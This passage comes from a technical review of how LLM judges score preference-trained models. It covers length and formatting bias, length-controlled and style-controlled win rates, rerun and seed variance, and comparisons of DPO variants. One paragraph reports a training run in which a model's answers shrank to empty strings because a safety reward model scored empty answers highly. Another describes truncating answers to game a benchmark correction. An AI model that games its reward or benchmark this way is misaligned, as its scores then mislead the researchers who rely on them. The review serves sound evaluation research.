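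### How much the choice of judge matters

When one answer is far longer than the other, how often it wins depends heavily on the judge. In Soumik's expansion pairs, the longer answer's win rate ranged from 44% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge to 72% with Llama 3.3 70B.

DPO usually changes length much less than this. Suppose the effect on the log-odds is proportional to the logarithm of the length ratio, and two models would otherwise be equal. Padding that makes one model's answers 20% longer would then raise its win rate by about 4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and lower it by about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests the choice of judge could easily determine which of two DPO variants wins when their scores differ by a few points.

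The same kind of estimate works for formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' run, which started from an SFT model that used little formatting, DPO raised the share of answers with lists by 18 points. Given GPT-4 Turbo's 76% preference for lists, this increase alone would add about 5 points to the win rate of an otherwise equal model. In the MultiPref runs described earlier, Markdown use rose by less than 4 points, which would add only about a point even under a judge with a strong format bias.

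Effects of this size are too small to explain the largest reported gains. Qu and colleagues found that DPO raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 3.7% to 17.7%, which multiplied its odds of winning by 5.6. With the same judge and similar training data, length multiplied Tülu 2's odds by only 1.3 to 1.5. Unless Llama 3 8B's answers grew far more than Tülu 2's did, most of its gain must have come from something other than length.

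## Length-controlled and style-controlled win rates

If a model's answers get longer and its win rate rises, the win rate alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from length. Researchers usually estimate length's contribution with a regression on the judge's verdicts, then remove it. They have also tried replacing the baseline answers with ones of matching length, and adding formatting variables to the regression.

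### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They can't observe this directly, because the judge evaluates only the answers that the model wrote, so they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and use it to predict the win rate at equal lengths.

For a prompt $x$, a tested answer $y_m$ and a baseline answer $y_b$, the regression predicts that the judge prefers the tested answer with probability

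$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(y_m) - \text{len}(y_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap split into three parts. The model term measures how much better or worse the tested model is overall.

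In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ is the regression weight on length. The tanh function keeps the standardised difference between $-1$ and 1, so another 100 words matter less when the gap is already large.

The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. Here $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ is how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. Dubois and colleagues include this term to make the other estimates more precise.

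To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average over the prompts:

$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805} \sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

The result keeps two properties of a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself because every term is zero. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, so their scores add up to 100%.

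In an invented example, the instruction term is zero and the tested model is worse than the baseline, with a model term of $-0.5$, but its answer is one standard deviation longer. If $\phi_m$ is 0.8, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.61$. The terms sum to 0.11, so the model's chance of winning is $\sigma(0.11) \approx 53\%$. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 38\%$. If this prompt were typical, the model would narrowly beat the baseline on the raw win rate but clearly lose on the corrected one.

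If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the length term would be 0.77 and the chance of winning would be 57%. The first standard deviation of extra length therefore adds 15 percentage points, and the second adds only 4.

The correction raises the score of a model that writes less than the baseline. Models often do, because the baseline GPT-4 Turbo answers average about 364 words, according to Hu and colleagues. Tülu 2 7B averaged 204 words before DPO and 283 after, so its length-controlled win rate estimates how it would score with longer answers than either version usually writes.

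### How the regression is fitted

Dubois and colleagues first ran one regression across all the models on the leaderboard to estimate $\gamma_x$ for each of the 805 prompts. They then held those values fixed and estimated $\theta_m$, $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ separately for each model, using cross-validation and a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

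This also means that each model has its own length weight, $\phi_m$, estimated from that model's 805 verdicts, even though a judge's preference for length should be roughly the same whichever model wrote the answer. The regression compares prompts on which the model wrote much more than the baseline with prompts on which it didn't, so other differences between those prompts can affect the estimate. If a model is good at essays, where it writes a lot, and bad at arithmetic, where it writes little, the regression may attribute some of the difference in performance to length.

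Several of the papers described earlier changed AlpacaEval's judge or baseline. The leaderboard's values of $\gamma_x$ come from comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, so they may fit these modified tests poorly. The main effect is probably some loss of precision, since the instruction term is there only to account for variation between prompts.

A further, weak penalty on $\phi_m$ guards against gaming. Someone could keep only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The cut answers would nearly all lose, and an ordinary regression would attribute those losses to length. The model term would then mostly reflect the hand-picked answers, and the predicted win rate at equal length would be far too high. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder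 to length.

Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers in this way. The raw win rate after truncation was 3.7%, while the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty hardly changed the scores of ordinary models. It still leaves 8.5 points of undeserved win rate, but the trick in this form does not raise GPT-4's score, since the GPT-4 versions in their leaderboard extract all had length-controlled win rates of at least 30% with their answers intact.

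### Tests of the correction

If the correction works, telling a model to write more or less should not change its score much. Dubois and colleagues gave six models three versions of AlpacaEval's prompts: unchanged, with an instruction to be as concise as possible, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible.

Each cell gives the raw win rate first and the length-controlled one second.

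| Tested model | Concise (%) | Standard (%) | Verbose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 2.9 / 6.8 |

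The correction reduced the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across the instructions from 41 points to less than 10, and it removed nearly all of the instructions' effect on Mixtral's win rate.

The length correction worked less well for the other models. Claude 2.1's corrected score still moved by 12 points, compared with 15 for its raw score. Because the corrected scores start higher, odds are a fairer comparison. Going from concise to verbose multiplied Claude 2.1's odds of winning by 3.2 before the correction and by 2.0 after it. For Alpaca 7B, it multiplied the odds by about 1.5 in both cases. Some of the remaining effect may be legitimate, because a concise answer can leave out something useful.

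Length control also changed the leaderboard. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO and using the best of 16 answers to each prompt had a raw win rate of 34.9%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8%. The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and GPT-4's averaged 1,140. After the correction for length, their win rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%. In general, proprietary models gained from the correction, and open models trained on preferences lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues think open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias.

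The other main test of length-controlled AlpacaEval was its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (bootstrap p = 0.07). LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.91 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on 20 top models. Correlations usually fall when the models are closer in quality, and variants of DPO trained on the same pairs are often closer still. A correlation of 0.98 across very different models is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark can rank two such variants.

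The Arena's voters also tend to prefer longer answers. In the votes audited earlier, the winning answers were 20% longer on average. The corrected score's better agreement with these votes suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's length bias was stronger than the voters', but it doesn't show that the score is free of length bias.

Dubois and colleagues compared the regression with two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate gives equal weight to the average win rate on prompts where the tested answer is longer and the average on prompts where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw score by a function of the average length difference.

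| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity instructions | Gain from truncation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced version is easy to game because one of its two groups can be tiny. If someone truncates nearly every answer, the few intact answers longer than the baseline's determine half the score. Length normalisation did surprisingly well for such a simple method and was harder to game than the regression, but its results no longer have the properties of a win rate.

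### Matching the baseline's length

Hu and colleagues changed the baseline instead of the score. For AdapAlpaca, they had GPT-4 Turbo write five more sets of answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The test compares each of the tested model's answers with the baseline answer from the same band.

AdapAlpaca measures something slightly different from the regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval. The regression estimates how the tested model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline normally does, while AdapAlpaca compares the model's actual answers with baseline answers of about the same length.

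The matching is fairly coarse. Baseline answers average 146 words in the lowest band and 355 in the next, so a tested answer of 195 words will usually be compared with a shorter baseline answer, and one of 205 words with a much longer one. DPO probably lengthened many of Tülu 2 7B's answers enough to cross the boundary between these bands. If so, AdapAlpaca understates DPO's gain, and length may account for less of the improvement than the third to a half estimated earlier.

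Hu and colleagues also asked 25 human raters, all researchers or professionals in the technology industry, to compare both kinds of baseline with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written under three instructions. The last column below shows their verdicts on the length-matched comparisons.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | AdapAlpaca (%) | People, matched lengths (%) |
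|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Length control has been criticised as unreliable because its scores differ by up to 24 points from people's verdicts on the *standard* comparisons. This criticism is unfair, since those verdicts include the preference for length that the correction is supposed to remove. People's verdicts at matched lengths are a better reference. The length-controlled scores differ from them by 6, 2 and 10 points, and AdapAlpaca's by about one point each. AdapAlpaca has an advantage here because its judge compared the same pairs as the raters, while the regression used for length control predicts the results of comparisons that never took place.

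With the concise instruction, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B oddly won less often against the length-matched baseline (6.1% and 7.4%) than against the standard one (11.1% and 13.2%). The matched baseline should have been the easier opponent, because GPT-4 Turbo's answers of under 200 words beat its own standard answers only 21% of the time. Hu and colleagues don't explain this, so the close agreement between AdapAlpaca and the raters deserves some caution.

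Researchers can apply the length-control regression to existing judgments, but AdapAlpaca needs new baseline answers and new judgments. It also assumes that GPT-4 Turbo writes equally well at every length, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Adding formatting to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to formatting as well as length. LMSYS was the research group behind Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Its "style control" adds four features to the fit: the length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Model A then beats model B with probability

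$$\sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right),$$

where $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer and $w_k$ is its weight. The leaderboard then ranks the models by $\theta$, which no longer includes the effect of the four features.

Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalising, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term would count both pairs as a difference of 20 tokens.

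Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

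These small weights can still move a model several places, because some models use much more formatting than others.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for Markdown alone moved it up eight. Part of that eight-place rise is due to length, because the Markdown weights absorb some of length's effect when the regression leaves length out. But adding Markdown to a regression that already included length still moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 10th and GPT-4o mini from 8th to 11th.

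This regression uses the same weights for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each. Shared weights are estimated from far more data, and they fit the assumption that voters' preferences don't depend on which model wrote an answer. But they also give every model the same deduction for length, whether or not its extra text is useful.

LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* describes a test of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, originally judged by GPT-4 Turbo, that also has optional style control. The style-control weights should be estimated from the judge's own verdicts. Bold text has the smallest weight in the human votes, but GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured it in matched pairs, so weights estimated from human votes would probably correct too little for bold text.

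### Current practice

Style control has become a standard part of human-vote leaderboards. Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to the announcement of its historical dataset. It has also released the code for the style-controlled rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the version of style control used on the company's rival leaderboard.

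Chen, Chiang and colleagues expanded the list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena added two more terms in May 2026, after it began collecting votes in the middle of ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation.

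In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Style weights from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, which also matters for tests like AlpacaEval that mix many kinds of prompt.

AlpacaEval's published correction covers only length. Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers could correct for other biases, such as a preference for lists, by adding terms to the same regression.

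### What the corrections miss or remove by mistake

A length term does little to correct for formatting. If training leads a model to use more lists and bold text without changing the length of its answers, the length term stays the same, and the model term absorbs the whole benefit of the formatting as if the answers were better. Extra lists could add about 5 points in one of Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs, and length control would remove only the part that correlated with longer answers. Even full style control covers only the features that someone thought to count, so a confident tone or a closing offer of further help would still raise the win rate.

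The corrections can also remove credit that a model deserves. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable influence on the judge, so their correction removes every effect that an answer has through its length. In the earlier example about freezing rice, the advice on reheating added 14 words. If answers with such advice win more often, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, and the corrected score loses the benefit of the advice. LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and describes its own analysis as observational for this reason.

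This may have happened when GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to be detailed, relevant and logical. The instruction raised its raw win rate from 50% to 70%, but its length-controlled win rate was 49%, which would mean the whole gain came from length. People still preferred these answers 59% of the time at matched lengths, so the correction seems to have removed a real improvement along with the effect of length. The comparison isn't exact, because the two baselines differ.

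A more technical problem is that when the two models' answers hardly overlap in length, the regression has to extrapolate to equal lengths. Suppose the tested answers are longer by 2.5 standard deviations on average, and about two thirds of the differences lie between 1.5 and 3.5. Their tanh ranges only from 0.91 to 1.00, so the length term is almost constant and nearly impossible to distinguish from the model term.

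For example, a model term of $-0.5$ with a length weight of 0.8 predicts a win rate between 56% and 57% over this range. A model term of 0.27 with a length weight of zero predicts 57% throughout. 805 verdicts are too few to distinguish these fits, yet the first gives a length-controlled win rate of 38% and the second 57%. The penalty on the length weight favours the second fit, which leaves the score uncorrected.

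Hu and colleagues grouped extra baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo by length and compared each group with the model's standard answers. Because the same model wrote both sets, the corrected win rate should stay near 50%.

| Word limit | Mean words | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
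| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The correction works reasonably well for the first four bands. In the last band, the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the corrected one by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which would explain a small drop in both. The 18-point drop looks more like a failure of extrapolation, since these answers are on average two and a half times as long as the standard ones.

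DPO on public preference pairs rarely changes length this much, so response lengths before and after training still overlap heavily. Extrapolation is a bigger concern for models that already write far more or far less than the 364-word baseline before training.

These corrections change only the score. If part of a DPO model's win rate came from padding, the model still pads its answers, and its users still have to read the padding. Reporting only a length-controlled win rate can hide a doubling in answer length, so papers should report the raw win rate and mean length alongside it.

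## What repeats and what varies when training is rerun

Length control tries to remove a bias from a single score, while rerunning the training addresses chance variation. A model trained with another seed will score a little higher or lower. Averaging several runs evens out these differences but does not remove a bias that all the runs share.

### Content, bias and noise

Write the gain in win rate measured in run $i$ as

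$$G_i = Q + B + \varepsilon_i.$$

$Q$ is the part that comes from better content, $B$ is the part that comes from length and style, and $\varepsilon_i$ is run noise, which averages to zero over many runs. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ independent runs has standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$. $B$ has no subscript because every run uses the same pairs and the same judge, so most of the bias is the same in every run.

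Suppose better content adds 2 points to a model's score, length and style add 4, and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 1 point. Five runs will average about 6 points, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ and a 95% interval of roughly 4.8 to 7.2. The true content gain of 2 lies far outside that interval. A hundred runs would cut the standard error to 0.1, but the estimate would still be 4 points too high.

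The formula is a simplification. Win rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so effects add up better in log-odds than in percentage points. $B$ can also vary a little, because one run may lengthen the answers more than another. Averaging across runs removes that variation but leaves the typical size of $B$.

Reruns usually share their test prompts too. A win rate of 11% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of prompts alone. If these prompts suit models trained on UltraFeedback, every rerun scores higher, and only testing on new prompts would reveal this.

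### The Tülu 2 rerun

Lu and colleagues ran DPO on Tulu2-13B-SFT with the binarised UltraFeedback pairs, using $\beta = 0.1$, three epochs and one seed. They then used AlpacaEval 2 to score the resulting model and the DPO model that Tülu 2's developers had released. GPT-4 Turbo judged all three models below. Changes from the SFT model are in brackets.

| Model | Mean tokens | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
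|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 262 | 5.09 | 9.99 |
| Released DPO model | 382 (+120) | 11.45 (+6.36) | 13.70 (+3.71) |
| DPO rerun | 372 (+110) | 10.66 (+5.57) | 15.02 (+5.03) |

The rerun DPO model reproduced 92% of the released DPO model's extra tokens and 88% of its raw gain. After length control, however, the rerun ranks above the released model, because the control removes 42% of the released model's gain but only 10% of the rerun's.

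The two models' answers differ by just ten tokens on average, so length should contribute about equally to both gains. Noise more likely explains the discrepancy, since any error in a model's own length weight directly changes its corrected score.

Averaged over the two models, DPO's gain is 6.0 points before length control and 4.4 after, so length accounts for about a quarter of it. DPO multiplied the two models' odds of winning by 2.4 and 2.2 before length control and by 1.4 and 1.6 after, so length accounts for about half of the improvement in odds. That share is close to the third to a half estimated from Hu and colleagues' length-matched test.

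Hu and colleagues' figures also help separate measurement noise from training noise, because evaluating Tülu 2 13B again hardly changed the measured gain from DPO. Their raw win rates, presumably for the same released models, are both about 0.7 points below those of Lu and colleagues, but the gain is the same 6.4 points.

Lu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, which updates the reference model during training. The resulting model's answers averaged 400 tokens, with a raw win rate of 12.17% and a length-controlled win rate of 14.24%. Across the three DPO models, the raw win rate rises with answer length, but the model with the shortest answers has the highest length-controlled win rate. A length effect would produce this pattern, though three models are too few to establish one.

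The rerun is good evidence that the raw gain did not come from a lucky seed or a quirk of the original code. It can't show how much of the gain came from length or style, because it reused the same preference pairs, starting model and type of judge. The exact-answer scores were also close to the released model's, and they are separate evidence about content.

### A starting model that hardly changed

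In a counterexample from the same paper, Lu and colleagues ran DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, with the same UltraFeedback data. Its answers averaged 421 tokens before training and 422 after. The raw win rate rose from 22.57% to 23.34%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.92% to 23.20%. The standard error of a raw win rate near 23% is about 1.5 points, so there is no clear gain.

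Lu and colleagues think the length stayed stable because Meta had already put the model through SFT, RLHF and DPO. This is plausible because the model's answers were already longer than Tülu 2's were after DPO, and UltraFeedback's chosen answers average only 198 words. Pairs of that length contain little information about whether a 420-token answer should be longer.

But earlier training can't be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO on the same model with UltraFeedback, its answers became 21% longer. DPO's exact solution also multiplies the reference model's odds of a longer answer by the same factor however developers trained that model, so it doesn't predict that earlier training would prevent longer answers.

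The learning rate may explain some of the difference. Lu and colleagues used $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama 3 and $10^{-6}$ for Tülu 2, so Llama 3's updates were smaller.

Lu and colleagues also trained the model for one epoch with SamPO, their modified DPO loss, at five values of $\beta$, and its answer length varied between these runs.

| $\beta$ | Mean tokens | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
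|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 317 | 24.81 | 33.12 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 27.88 | 29.06 |
| 0.5 | 424 | 26.71 | 26.71 |

At the smallest $\beta$, which lets the model move furthest from the reference, the answers became about 100 tokens shorter. They may have moved towards the length of the answers in UltraFeedback. That run has the lowest raw win rate of the three but the highest corrected win rate, so which $\beta$ looks best depends on the metric.

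The Llama 3 result fits two explanations of Tülu 2's gain. Most of the gain may have come from longer answers, which would explain why Llama 3, whose answers did not get longer, gained little. Tülu 2 also started from a much lower win rate and had more to learn about content, which could explain its larger gain. Either way, the same pairs and loss gave a gain of six points with one starting model and almost none with the other.

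### New data mistaken for a better loss

A rerun can also fall far short of a released model because the data has changed. Lu and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 43.42% for the released version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with SimPO, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. When they trained the same starting model with SimPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs, the win rate was 31.29%.

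The released model had learned from different pairs, so this only looks like a failed replication. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) kept only UltraFeedback's prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct generated five new answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, scored them. The best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. They wanted to train the model on text close to what it would write itself.

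Meng and colleagues also ran DPO on these regenerated pairs, so readers can examine the effects of the data and the loss separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with Lu and colleagues' runs in the column for the original pairs.

| Model | Original pairs (%) | Regenerated pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, before training | 22.9 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 23.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 31.3 | 44.7 |

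In these runs, the data mattered more than the loss. Regenerating the preference pairs raised the gain over the starting model by about 14 points for DPO and 10 for SimPO. On the same data, SimPO led DPO by 8 points with the original pairs and by 4 with the regenerated ones. The released SimPO model and Lu and colleagues' DPO model differ by 20 points, and a reader who compared them might wrongly credit the loss with the whole difference.

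The comparison is rough because two different teams trained and scored the models. The teams' scores differ by 3 points for the starting model and 1 point for the released SimPO model, far too little to explain the gap. Tuning could explain more of it, because Meng and colleagues tuned each method thoroughly, while Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same across methods.

The regenerated pairs raised the win rate without making answers longer. In Meng and colleagues' evaluation, the starting model's answers averaged 1,899 characters, the DPO model's 1,837 and the SimPO model's 1,825. Some of the gain may still come from style. Zhang and colleagues found that using a reward model to pick the best of many sampled answers increased the use of lists and bold text, and selection with PairRM could have had the same effect. On five exact-answer benchmarks, the released SimPO model averaged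 60.5, slightly below the starting model's 61.1, while the rerun averaged 64.1.

Meng and colleagues also report much better results when a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, ranked the generated answers. Researchers should therefore check which data files the original model used before rerunning training, and confirm that two losses were trained on the same files before comparing them.

### Variation between seeds

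Interpreting a difference of a point or two between scores requires knowing how much a recipe's score varies by chance. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with an iterative version of SamPO on three seeds. The raw win rates were 30.7%, 29.7% and 30.0%, and the length-controlled win rates were 35.1%, 34.4% and 34.0%, with a standard deviation of about half a point for each measure. Mean length varied little, at 377, 372 and 378 tokens.

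If the Tülu 2 runs are about as noisy, chance can't explain their raw gain of six points, but it could easily explain the 0.8-point difference between the released model and the rerun. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, since a sample standard deviation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.

Noise can also be much larger than this. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with *online* DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. Each setting has three seeds, though these are not reruns on fixed pairs. The same judge also measured the win rate against the SFT model. The last column shows the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. All four rows come from runs that picked training pairs at random.

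| Labeller and judge | Trained model | Prompts | Win rate (%, mean ± SD) | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | 54.7 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | 58.1 ± 2.7 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 45.9 ± 25.8 | −10.4 ± 17.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 97.9 ± 1.3 | −5.3 ± 1.5 |

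The spread in the Skywork row is too wide for ordinary noise. The figures would fit two runs with win rates near 61% and a third that collapsed to about 16%, with its accuracy falling by some 30 points. In that case, the mean of 45.9% would not be close to the win rate of any run. Papers should list the score of every run, at least when there are only a few.

In the DeBERTa row, the win rate is 98% and benchmark accuracy fell by about five points, with little variation between seeds. The gain is easy to reproduce, but the models have got worse at other tasks, as happens when runs share a large bias.

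Oh and colleagues found an even more extreme case with Gemma 2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety. They sampled 16 answers at intervals during training. The average length fell from 206 characters to 4 by step 300, and from step 500 every answer was empty. The win rate rose from 50% to over 70%, evidently because Beaver scored an empty answer higher than many of the SFT model's answers.

### A software fault that hid the noise

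Running several seeds is useful only if the seed changes something. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the seed had no effect in many of the study's own runs. The training code used PyTorch's DistributedSampler to set the order of the data but never passed it the run's seed, so the sampler always used its default seed of 0. These runs started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so different seeds produced identical models.

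Li then fixed the fault and retrained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with five methods, using three seeds for each. The scores below are the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K, so they don't depend on an LLM judge.

| Method | Original score | Scores after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 |
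| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 |

The ranking of the methods' averages stayed the same, but the original DPO and SimPO scores were higher than all three new scores for each method. DPO's original score was 2 points above its new average, and SimPO's was 5. Before the fix, a reader would have seen the same scores from all three seeds and concluded that they were exact. Li suspects that other studies have the same fault. Scores that match to two decimal places across seeds are a good reason to check for it.

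### Twenty variants of DPO in 100 runs

The largest part of Li's study compares 20 versions of the DPO loss, each with five seeds, on the same 1.5B model. The preference pairs came from a model's attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the test was again exact-answer accuracy on GSM8K. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and the worst, SimPO, averaged 38.2%.

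Li compared each of the 19 other variants with DPO, using a significance threshold of $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$ to correct for multiple comparisons. None was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment could detect only large differences. If two variants are each as noisy as DPO, the difference between their five-run averages has a standard error of 1.4 points. A variant would need a true advantage of seven or eight points to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold. Li gives the required advantage as one point, which doesn't fit the measured noise. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points (p = 0.013) may well be real.

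The 100 runs may also be less independent than they seem. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which Li links to the same DistributedSampler fault. Yet the accuracy of every variant differs between seeds, and it isn't clear why if the training was identical.

SimPO probably did poorly because of its settings. Li trained it for three epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. Lu and colleagues had already reported that SimPO collapses with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and three epochs. The only significant result in the 100 runs may therefore be weak evidence about the loss itself.

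Exact-answer scoring doesn't remove the effect of formatting either. Li's main metric is strict and requires the answer in a set format, while a flexible version looks for the number elsewhere in the text. Before Li trained it, the 3B model scored 10.7% on the strict version and 62.9% on the flexible one. Among the 7B models, SimPO scored higher than DPO on the strict version (85.8% to 83.9%) but lower on the flexible one (81.0% to 85.0%). An automatic checker can therefore have its own format bias, although this is easier to find than a judge's because one can read the checker's rule.

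### Eight losses with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned and compared eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, then trained them on binarised UltraFeedback, trying at least six values of $\beta$ with three or four learning rates for most losses. LLM judges scored the models, mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

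For each loss, the best run at least doubled the SFT model's length-controlled win rate. At 3B, the SFT model scored 5.0%, and the best runs for the eight losses scored 10.3% to 11.4%. At 8B, the SFT model scored 10.3%. The best runs scored 26.8% to 28.3% with DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and 20.8% to 23.2% with APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT.

The higher-scoring losses are *pairwise*, which means they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The others are *pointwise* and separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's. If the grouping made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would be only 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on shifting both scores for a prompt together.

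Part of the gap may come from length, since the pairwise losses led by 7.4 points on the raw win rate but by 5.1 after length control. Length control reversed a ranking in Meng and colleagues' results on Mistral 7B Instruct. CPO, another relative of DPO, had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% to 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled one (23.8% to 26.8%). Across their experiments, CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

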